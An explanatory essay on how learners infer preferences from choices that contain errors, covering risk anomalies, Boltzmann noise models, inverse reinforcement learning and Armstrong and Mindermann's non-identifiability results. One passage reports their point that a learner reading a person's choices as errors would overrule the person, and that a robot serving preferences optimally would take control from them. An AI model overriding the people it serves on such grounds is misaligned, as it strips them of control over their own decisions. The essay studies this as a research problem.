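# Inferring preferences from agents whose errors grow with task complexity

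## Choices, preferences and errors: the background

Inferring preferences means working out what someone wants by watching what they choose. Economists do this when they use past purchases to estimate how car buyers would respond to a lower tax, and engineers do it when they train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The learner is the person or program that infers, and the agent is the one that chooses. Choices reflect errors as well as preferences, and agents tend to make more errors when the options are hard to value. A learner that overlooks this will mistake some of the agent's errors for preferences.

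A person holds a ticket that pays $25 with a 90% chance and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is $22.50. The person values the ticket at $19, meaning they would sell it for any higher sum and keep it if offered less. They may dislike risk enough to give up $3.50 of average payout to avoid it. Or they may not mind a risk of this size, but have estimated the ticket's value roughly, because valuing it properly takes effort, and come out too low.

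Suppose someone offers $20 for the ticket and a learner has to answer on the person's behalf. If the $3.50 reflects a dislike of risk, the learner should sell, since the person gets a dollar more than the ticket is worth to them. If it comes from a rough valuation, the learner should refuse, since selling loses the person $2.50 on average in exchange for a certainty they don't value. The two readings also lead to different guesses about the person's other decisions, because a dislike of risk should also affect how they buy insurance, while an error in valuing tickets may not.

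The $19 figure is illustrative but realistic. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), 25 graduate students gave a median value of $37 to a 90% chance of $50, which pays $45 on average. Halving both the prize and the answer gives $18.50 for a 90% chance of $25.

### Lotteries and expected utility

Economists call such a ticket a lottery, meaning a list of possible prizes with the probability of each. Its expected value is the sum of the prizes weighted by their probabilities, here 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $0 = $22.50. Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the lottery, here $19. Experimenters often measure the certainty equivalent through a series of choices. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) gave subjects a table in which each row offered a choice between the same lottery and a sure payment, which rose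 by a dollar from row to row. Oprea took the certainty equivalent from the row where the subject switched to the sure payment.

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice between lotteries. The agent assigns each prize a utility *u* and ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. Utility need not be proportional to dollars. If we set *u*(0) = 0, the $19 valuation only requires that *u*(19) = 0.9 × *u*(25), so the last six dollars add little utility. Taken alone, the $3.50 gap is therefore consistent with the theory.

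The theory does restrict how an agent's choices relate to one another. Its central rule is the independence axiom, under which an agent who prefers lottery L to lottery M should keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. People break this rule in ways that the economist Maurice Allais first pointed out in 1953, and the simplest of these is the common ratio effect. In a classic version from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), the agent first chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice cuts both winning probabilities to a quarter of their original values, giving a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people take the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second.

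An agent who maximizes expected utility cannot do this. Preferring the sure $3,000 means that *u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × *u*(3,000) > 0.2 × *u*(4,000), so the agent must also prefer the safer option in the second pair, whatever *u* is. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the effect.

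The other regularity that matters here is the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. These are median certainty equivalents from Tversky and Kahneman's students:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 (expected value $5) | $78 (expected value $95) |
| Losing $100 | −$8 (expected value −$5) | −$84 (expected value −$95) |

The students overvalued a small chance of a gain and undervalued a gain that was nearly certain. Their attitude to risk reversed for losses. They would pay extra to avoid an unlikely loss but gambled to avoid a likely one. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four of these tendencies.

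One might hope that some suitably bent utility function would produce all of this, but the same experiment's medians rule that out. The students valued a 50% chance of $50 at $21 and a 25% chance of $100 at $25. As $25 is better than $21, a quarter of *u*(100) must exceed half of *u*(50), which makes *u*(100) more than 2 times *u*(50). They also valued a 90% chance of $50 at $37 and a 50% chance of $100 at $36. That puts half of *u*(100) below nine tenths of *u*(50), which makes *u*(100) less than 1.8 times *u*(50). No function can satisfy both. (Medians pool different people, so this is a fact about the typical answers and not a proof about any one student.)

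A risk anomaly is a regular pattern of choices that expected utility theory does not allow or cannot plausibly explain. Tversky and Kahneman accounted for one such anomaly, the fourfold pattern, with prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. The theory describes the choices well, but it does not settle whether the odd weights reflect people's preferences or their errors. Oprea notes long-standing ambivalence about this in the literature on prospect theory.

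### Rewards, planners and noisy choice

In machine learning, a reward function is a numerical description of what the agent wants, and for lotteries it is the same thing as utility. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases and limits. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. In the largest IRL application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), engineers fitted a model of travelers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

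The $19 valuation could come from a reward function that flattens out near $25 and a planner that maximizes it exactly, or from a reward function that counts dollars and a planner that values lotteries carelessly. Both pairs give the same policy for this ticket, which is to sell for anything above $19. Rawat and Rust stress that, in general, many reward functions can account for the same behavior. The learner therefore has to make an assumption about the planner.

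The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The agent picks option *a* with probability

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × value of *a*),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to", so that one divides by the sum of the same expression over all the options. In a single choice the value is just the reward; in a sequence of choices it also counts the rewards that the agent can expect later. With two options the formula reduces to

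P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of *a* − value of *b*))).

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it picks the better option almost every time. If β is 1 per dollar, the agent picks an option worth $1 more 73% of the time and one worth $3.50 more 97% of the time. Economists call β the precision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the size of β depends on the unit of utility, because doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

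Pitis derives the exponential form from two requirements. Better options must get higher probabilities, and the odds between two options must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. Given three options, the odds of *a* against *c* equal the odds of *a* against *b* times the odds of *b* against *c*. Adding value differences must therefore multiply the odds, and among increasing functions only the exponential does this. Pitis offers the requirements as standards for designing an agent, not as findings about people, and acknowledges that the second fails when options are similar.

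The formula also does not specify whether the randomness comes from the agent's errors or from preferences the observer cannot see. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats it as an inability to optimize the true reward. Econometricians derive the same formula from an agent who makes no errors. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, each option carries an extra bit of reward that the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent always takes the best option, but its choices look random to the observer.

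It still underlies much practical work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, people choose between two answers, and a program uses the two-option formula to fit a reward function to their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that such data can determine only differences in reward, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Developers typically hold β fixed across people and comparisons, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

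At a price of $19, the agent is as likely to sell the ticket as to keep it. For any β above zero, the model gives even odds only when the two values are equal, so the learner must conclude that the ticket is worth exactly $19 to the agent and cannot attribute the choices to a careless valuation. Other methods make the same assumption more openly. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to infer risk attitudes from choices, and assumes that the agent picks the option they prefer more than half the time. Someone who doesn't mind risk but misjudges the ticket breaks that assumption, because they will usually take an offer of $21 even though the ticket is worth $22.50 to them.

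Random answers can produce errors that lean to one side like this. The blog Data Colada points out that a person who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will on average land near the middle, which is too low for a 90% chance of $25 and too high for a 10% chance. Suppose someone gives the right answer of $22.50 for the 90% chance on 65% of occasions and a random answer, averaging $12.50, on the other 35%. Their average answer is 0.65 × $22.50 + 0.35 × $12.50 = $19. For the 10% chance, where the right answer is $2.50, their average is $6. These averages reproduce the gains half of the fourfold pattern, even though the person is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking.

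Noise can also confound tests of the common ratio effect, even when it favors neither option. Suppose an agent obeys expected utility theory but chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, and takes the sure $3,000 in 80% of cases. Quartering the winning probabilities also quarters the difference in expected utility, so the agent then picks the safer option in only 59% of cases. An observer who compared the two percentages would see a common ratio effect, even though the agent's preferences don't produce one.

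McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, objected that noise in people's choices could bias the existing evidence. They asked 900 people for valuations instead and found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that noise can bias valuations too. They would count only cases where the majority changes sides, because simple noise pulls choices towards 50:50 but not past it. By that count, 41% of the 143 studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the figures are 10% each, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid take as a sign that the effect depends on which prizes and probabilities the experimenter picks. Simple noise therefore probably explains some of the classic finding, but not all of it.

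### Difficulty, stakes and sensible shortcuts

The Boltzmann formula accounts for stakes, meaning how much the outcome matters to the agent, because choices become more reliable as the difference in value between the options grows. It has no term for task complexity. Oprea defines complexity as computer science does, as the amount of work needed to carry out the procedure that solves a problem properly. For a lottery, that is the work of combining the prizes and probabilities into a single value.

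The two can vary separately, and Oprea's experiments contain an example of each. Subjects saw lotteries as sets of boxes, one of which the computer would open at random. In one version 75 boxes out of 100 held $25, and in another 3 boxes out of 4 did. The prizes and the chances are identical, so the stakes are the same, but the second version makes for easier arithmetic. To change the stakes alone, one can leave the boxes as they are and alter the chance that the answer counts. Oprea's online subjects had a 20% chance of being paid for one of their decisions, while a group of university students was certain to be paid for one, which makes the incentive five times as large for the very same valuation. (As a test this second comparison is not clean, because the students were different people and had more training.)

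Oprea uses "preference" for the ordering of lotteries that matters for the agent's welfare, and "mistake" for a choice that departs from it. A mistake can still be sensible. When careful thought would take more effort than it is worth, it is better to decide by a quick rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer. How much thought a valuation is worth depends on its stakes and complexity.

In Oprea's online experiment, the gain from thinking harder could be much smaller than the value of the time it took. Each subject filled in 28 tables, and the 20% who were paid got the result of one random row from one random table. Suppose a subject is risk-neutral and the table for the 90% lottery runs from $1 to $25 in one-dollar steps. Valuing the lottery at $19 instead of $22.50 loses money only in the rows that offer $20, $21 and $22, where the subject gives up $2.50, $1.50 and $0.50. Given the chance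 that one of those rows decides the payment, the expected loss is about an eighth of a cent. Subjects earned $13.11 an hour on average, so half a second of their time was worth more. Valuing the lottery at $19 is a mistake, but it was reasonable not to think harder about it. The same rule could be ruinous if applied to a pension.

The distinction matters in practice because a learner that can multiply without effort has no reason to copy a shortcut that exists to save effort. Horter and colleagues make this argument about language models, which do not face the time pressure that pushes people towards quick rules. The argument applies only if the $19 came from a shortcut. An agent who truly dislikes risk gives the same answer, and "correcting" that agent's answer to $22.50 would be an error. To call the gap a mistake, the learner must assume which ordering counts for the agent's welfare. Observation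 alone cannot supply this normative assumption, although experiments that take the risk out of the lottery can challenge it.

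## Why behavior alone cannot reveal a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved part of a formal version of the claim that observation cannot supply a normative assumption, and argued for the rest. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows the agent's whole policy. It can therefore predict what the agent would do in any situation, even one that never arises, and further observation would teach it nothing. It only has to divide the policy into what the agent wants and how the agent goes about getting it.

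In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, *p*(*R*) is the policy that planner *p* produces from reward function *R*, and the two are compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. So even knowing the full policy does not let a learner rule out any reward function. They treat this as a case of David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

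Applied researchers now start from the premise that behavior alone cannot reveal a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. Because many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behavior, they needed an assumption about how participants plan, and chose to assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead. Their model predicted 64.7% of participants' actions on the road-crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method. This result is good evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about the reward, since all pairs that yield the same policy predict equally well.

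### One person's choices, read five ways

Someone who shows the common ratio effect chooses $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but chooses a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000.

Perhaps they make no errors and have unusual tastes. They may value every dollar equally, but hate ending up with nothing after refusing a sure $3,000 as much as they would hate losing $2,000. The 80% gamble is then worth 0.8 × $4,000 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $2,800 to them, less than the sure $3,000. The second pair has no sure option to refuse, so the riskier ticket is worth $800 to them and the safer one $750, which makes their choices in both pairs correct.

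Perhaps the person's preferences obey expected utility theory and their planner is faulty. At least two utility functions would then fit their choices. If they care only about dollars, the first choice is the error, because they treat 80% as if it were 70% and so value a $3,200 gamble at $2,800. If their utility is instead the square root of the prize, the first choice is correct, because the sure $3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. The second choice is then the error. The safer ticket has the higher expected utility, 13.7 against 12.6, but the person misses this because 20% and 25% look about the same to them and $4,000 is the larger prize.

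They might also have no tastes, so that no outcome is better or worse for them, and just follow the rule "take a sure thing if there is one, otherwise go for the bigger prize". Finally, they might want the exact opposite of what the person with unusual tastes wants, and always choose the option they like less.

| Reading | Where the person errs | Better option, first pair | Better option, second pair |
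|---|---|---|---|
| Hates refusing a sure thing and losing | Nowhere | $3,000 for sure | 20% chance of $4,000 |
| Wants dollars | First pair | 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |
| Has square-root utility | Second pair | $3,000 for sure | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Wants the opposite of the first row | Both pairs | 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Has no tastes | Nowhere | Either | Either |

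Each of the four possible ways to choose on this person's behalf is best under one of the first four rows. A learner that adopts any of the rows with errors will also infer that it can help by overruling the person. Armstrong and Mindermann note the uncomfortable implication that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

A version of the no-tastes reading has serious defenders, even though the last two rows of the table look silly. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes people as completing patterns learned from their society, with rational choice as one learned script among others. On this view, people's preferences result from that process and don't cause their behavior. Its defenders argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation,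 favors the theory because it accounts for the behavior without positing a utility function for every context.

A learner that acts on the wrong reward function can perform very poorly under the true one. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it gets and the most that any policy could get. For any policy the learner adopts, some reward function consistent with the agent's behavior gives that policy at least half of the worst regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

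Every reward function has a negative. If *R* is the reward function with the widest gap *D* between its best and worst policies, the losses of the learner's policy under *R* and −*R* always add up to *D*, so it must lose at least *D*/2 under one of them. For example, if two options are worth 1 and −1 but the learner doesn't know which is which, a coin toss loses 1 on average, and picking either option outright risks losing 2.

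### Why the simplest explanation is no safer

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists still manage to draw sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask what happens when the learner favors pairs with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of the thing in question. They construct three pairs that fit any policy π and tell the learner nothing useful:

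- An indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The first of these is the person with no tastes. Under the greedy pair, the person earns a point for taking the sure $3,000 and a point for taking the 20% ticket, because those are the options they chose. Under the anti-greedy pair, they lose a point for each choice and always choose the worst option available.

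These degenerate pairs are also very simple. Start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it may be. A program that prints this pair needs only a short extra instruction to print the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward. From the policy, a few more instructions build any of the three degenerate pairs. If the additions take *c* bits, then

complexity of a degenerate pair ≤ complexity of the simplest compatible pair + *c*.

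If the simplest pair needs a million bits and *c* is a few hundred, a learner that looks for short descriptions will rank the degenerate pairs very near the top.

A similar argument shows that the learner can get the sign of the reward wrong. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that first negates the reward function and then applies *p*. Giving −*R* to −*p* negates the reward twice, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The negated pair therefore fits the policy perfectly, and its complexity differs from that of the original by at most *c*. This is also true of the correct pair, so there is always an account of similar complexity in which the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

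These results are proved, but they depend on the programming language, because a short description in one language may be a long one in another. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is written "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning that *c* is small, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. In practice this requirement is modest, because the language only needs short ways to apply a function, negate an expression and find the largest item in a list, and ordinary languages have them.

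Their other assumption is harder to defend. They conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgments about what is and isn't a bias, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Without this assumption, the learner might still be safe, because the reasonable pair could be the simplest and the degenerate pairs all slightly longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. The reversed pair could also be longer than the reasonable one, and therefore less likely, since the bound does not determine which of the two is shorter.

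The main argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about errors. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large that bias is for each person and product, and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. From the pair one could compute the person's regret in every situation they might face. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the regret is the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior without finding one.

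One can accept all of this and still doubt the conclusion, because the reasonable pair may add little to the complexity of the policy, which is already huge. If people have wants and imperfect ways of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces their behavior may well work by representing both, and outputting the pair would then take almost no extra code. On the other hand, a program that has to output a policy and a catalog of errors will be longer than one that outputs the policy alone, unless some simple rule produces the catalog from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule, so the conclusion seems plausible, but this is far from a proof and it remains a conjecture.

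Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalize the greedy pair, because the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action. But the indifferent planner doesn't use its reward function, so it runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but still allows mixtures that use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

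### Evidence from agreement, speech, brains and evolution

People routinely judge one another's preferences and errors, and they often agree. Someone who sees a tourist walk confidently towards the wrong platform can tell that the tourist wants to catch the train. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. The agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such assumptions into a learner, because it suggests that there is a definite set to copy.

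The evidence on risk anomalies is less encouraging. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, the family of choices that includes the common ratio effect, and found that participants disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A learner that copies human judgment would therefore have no agreed answer to copy in these cases.

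The same experiment complicates asking the person what they want, because speech is behavior, and a complete policy already includes the person's reply to any question. If the person says "my second choice was a mistake", the learner should usually accept that, but this assumes that people's considered statements reveal what they want. If the person's answer changes depending on who argued with them last, the learner also has to decide which answer to accept.

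Looking inside an agent can reveal more about its reward than watching its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to hold those tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, reading its code could show which reward it had, because the version that wanted money would call when it estimated a high chance of winning, and the version that wanted to flatter Bob would call when it estimated a low one.

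But this works only if the variable labeled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labeled. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a further function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would contain normative assumptions. They might be easier to defend than assumptions about choices alone, because the internal steps rule out many planners that merely give the right output. For example, the indifferent planner is a poor description of a brain that visibly compares two prizes.

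Evolution is another source of evidence. If natural selection shaped human thinking to use limited brainpower well, researchers could try to work out which shortcuts were efficient for our ancestors and treat the resulting biases as part of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. It also requires human goals to roughly match evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

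### When the learner knows the planner

Standard IRL has an ambiguity of its own, which is much milder because it takes the planner as known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the exact result for agents who choose by a version of the Boltzmann model. Let *s* be the agent's present situation, *s*′ the next one, and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of reward at each later step. Two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when they differ by

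Φ(*s*) − γ × (expected value of Φ(*s*′)),

where Φ can be any bounded function that assigns a number to each situation. Adding a term of this kind is called potential shaping. It works like a series of loans: the agent receives Φ(*s*) now and repays the discounted value of Φ(*s*′) in the next step, where it also receives Φ(*s*′) as a new loan. Everything after the first payment cancels out. Each course of action gains the same total, Φ of the starting situation, so the agent has no reason to change its behavior.

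In a single choice, shaping adds the same constant to every option. Economists remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each situation. In a classic model of bus maintenance, for example, the analyst fixes the cost of a new engine and estimates everything else relative to it. Kang stresses that this normalization doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to depend on an action's outcome as well. This adds a second ambiguity, because behavior then reveals only the average reward of an action across its possible outcomes. Under the Boltzmann model, the learner still ranks every policy correctly despite both ambiguities, as long as it uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned that reward.

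That guarantee does not hold in a new environment, as the ticket from the previous section shows. Suppose the learner knows that the agent maximizes expected reward, that a sure dollar is worth one unit, and that the agent values a 90% chance of $25 at $19. Winning might be worth $21.11 and losing $0, or winning might be worth $22 and losing −$8 because losing is very disappointing. Both accounts give the ticket an average value of $19. If the chance of winning drops to 50%, the ticket is worth $10.56 under the first account and $7 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove a much stronger result. After any change in the probabilities, however small, there are reward functions that fit the old behavior equally well but are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows.

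With a known planner, the learner can fix this by watching the agent in more environments, here by also asking for the value of the 50% ticket. More environments do not help when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the learner sees the agent's behavior in every environment. Evidence that comes with assumptions about the planner could help, such as choices in tasks that have a right answer.

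An agent's behavior is also hard to predict when its beliefs are unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system is competent, maximizes a measurable target, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. In one example, the system chooses treatments for a disease that is also influenced by blood pressure, and the question is what it would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has done so far but favor opposite treatments for these patients, so an observer cannot tell which the system would choose. In general, its past behavior only narrows the range of what it might do. Beliefs could also explain the common ratio effect. A person who suspects that the experimenter's "80%" is really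 a bit less may have ordinary tastes, calculate perfectly and still take the sure $3,000.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No learner will have an exactly correct planner, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate study this for the standard models. They find no kind of error that a learner can safely make if it assumes the agent is perfectly optimal. The Boltzmann model tolerates some error, and how much depends on what the learner needs. To identify the best action in every situation, it is enough that the real agent takes the best action more often than any other. Ranking all policies correctly requires the learner to be right about everything except the precision β.

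This tolerance covers a wrong β that is the same in every situation, but not a precision that falls as problems get harder. Suppose the learner assumes a β of 1 per dollar. In an easy choice, the better option is worth $1 more and the agent's real precision is 2, so they pick it 88% of the time. The learner infers a difference of $2. In a hard choice, the better option is worth $1.50 more and the real precision is 0.5, so the agent picks it 68% of the time. The learner infers a difference of $0.75. It has identified the better option in both cases, but if it can secure only one of them for the agent, it will secure the one worth an extra $1 instead of the one worth an extra $1.50.

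Biased errors mislead a learner more. If the person who wants dollars usually takes the sure $3,000, which is the worse option for them, a learner using the Boltzmann model will conclude that it is the better one.

Skalse and Abate also show that a learner can infer a very wrong reward if it is even slightly wrong about the probabilities the agent faces or how strongly the agent discounts the future. These worst-case results show that bad cases exist, not that they are typical. Experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, which Skalse and Abate cite, are more encouraging. A wrong planner also led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. Skalse and Abate leave planners based on prospect theory to future work, so there is no comparable analysis for the planners that matter most for risk anomalies.

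### Sets of rewards instead of a single one

An observer can avoid relying on a detailed model of how an agent plans by assuming less and accepting a less precise answer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an agent that is still learning and assumes only that its average regret tends to zero over time. In general, the observer can then infer only which action the agent prefers in each situation, not how the other actions compare. Inference can be harder in games. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that watching one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find a reward that reproduces a player's best responses.

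*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses feasible reward sets. For each person observed, someone declares a limit ε on how far that person's behavior falls short of the best possible. The set contains every reward function under which all the observed people stay within their limits. New data can only shrink this set, and with enough variety the method can recover the rewards that make the ideal behavior optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to behaving ideally. The set always includes some useless rewards, such as one that is the same for everything, so the learner needs a further rule for choosing within the set.

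The declared limits are normative assumptions in numerical form, and the person with the common ratio effect shows how much depends on them. Set the utility of nothing to 0 and that of $4,000 to 1, and let *x* be the utility of $3,000. Choosing the sure $3,000 falls short by 0.8 − *x* if *x* is below 0.8. Choosing the 20% ticket falls short by 0.25*x* − 0.2 if *x* is above 0.8. Applying the same limit to each choice gives:

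| Limit ε on each error | Values of *x* that remain | Wants dollars (*x* = 0.75) | Square-root utility (*x* = 0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 to 0.84 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 0.02 | 0.78 to 0.88 | Excluded | Possible |
| 0.05 | 0.75 to 1 | Possible | Possible |

The choices are the same in every row, but a learner that allows errors of up to 0.02 will conclude that the person dislikes risk, while one that allows errors of up to 0.05 can't tell whether they do. The assumed limit has to be true as well as precise, because Kim and colleagues' guarantee that the right rewards stay in the set holds only if nobody's errors exceed that limit.

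Economists who study bidding face the same trade-off. In *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the analyst looks for every combination of a bidder's value and regret that fits the observed bids. The more regret the analyst allows, the wider the range of possible values. The analyst can pick a single value by choosing the one that implies the least regret. For the common ratio choices, that value is *x* = 0.8, which implies no regret because the person would be indifferent between the options in both pairs. This rule would therefore attribute the common ratio effect to indifference in both pairs, even for someone who firmly prefers the sure $3,000.

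## How difficulty enters the error model

A learner that assumes a constant precision β misestimates preferences when choices vary in difficulty. Suppose option *a* is worth 1 more than option *b* in two problems, one easy and one hard. The agent's precision is 2 in the easy problem and 0.5 in the hard one, so the agent picks *a* 88% of the time in the first and 62% in the second. The learner estimates the value gap by dividing the log odds, ln(P(*a*)/P(*b*)), by β. The log odds in the hard problem are about 0.5, so a learner that assumes β = 2 infers a gap of 0.25, a quarter of the true one.

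More data will not fix this, because further observations of the 62% only make the learner more confident in its estimate of 0.25. Estimating a single β for both problems doesn't fix it either. Even a learner that knew the gap was 1 in both problems would estimate β at about 1.1, which predicts 75% in both, too low for the easy problem and too high for the hard one.

Constant precision is still a common assumption in IRL. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the expert's precision is constant and known to the learner. The paper shows that its guarantees still hold if the learner has the wrong value, but with an extra error term.

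### Noise, a pull towards a default, or a dislike of complexity

Complexity, written *c* below, can affect choices in at least three ways. It may simply make them noisier. The learner then keeps the Boltzmann formula but lets precision fall as complexity rises:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*c*) × (value of *a* − value of *b*))).

In hard problems the agent's choices drift towards 50:50 but never past it.

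Complexity may also pull valuations towards a default. Someone who is unsure what a ticket is worth may start from a middling figure and adjust too little. If *v* is the ticket's real value to the agent and *d* is the default, they act as if the value were

*v*′ = *w*(*c*) × *v* + (1 − *w*(*c*)) × *d*,

where the weight *w*(*c*) is 1 in a trivial problem and falls towards 0 as complexity grows. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how unsure they were about which decision was best for them. The less sure people were, the less they responded to the stated probabilities, which moved average behavior towards an intermediate option. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Graeber describe these people as acting on probabilities that lie closer to an "ignorance prior", the odds one would assume knowing nothing. For a ticket with two possible results that is naturally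 50%, which makes the default value of a ticket for $25 equal to $12.50. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral attenuation*, found the same link between uncertainty and weak responses in 93% of their experiments. The weakening shrank or disappeared when the problem was easy.

Finally, the agent may dislike complexity itself. They then rank lotteries by

*V* = expected utility − *k* × *C*,

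where *C* measures the lottery's complexity and *k* how much the agent minds it. If this is a genuine preference, an agent who picks the lottery with the highest *V* makes no error.

A pull toward *d* and a dislike of complexity can lead the agent to place the same value on a ticket. With *d* = $12.50 and *w* = 0.8, the pull makes a 90% chance of $25 worth 0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50 to the agent. A dislike of complexity worth $2 also gives $20.50, but the learner should accept an offer of $21 for the ticket only if the cause is a dislike. The learner can distinguish the two with a second ticket that has a 10% chance of $25. This ticket pays $2.50 on average, but the agent would value it at $4.50 under the pull and $0.50 under the dislike.

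Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, which is more than its expected value of $5. A dislike of complexity can't explain this, because it only lowers valuations. A pull toward a fixed value, with a constant weight, doesn't fit their answers either. They valued a 95% chance at $78, so such a pull would put the 50% chance halfway between the two, at $46, but they valued it at $36. Something else, such as a real dislike of risk, probably lowered their valuations as well.

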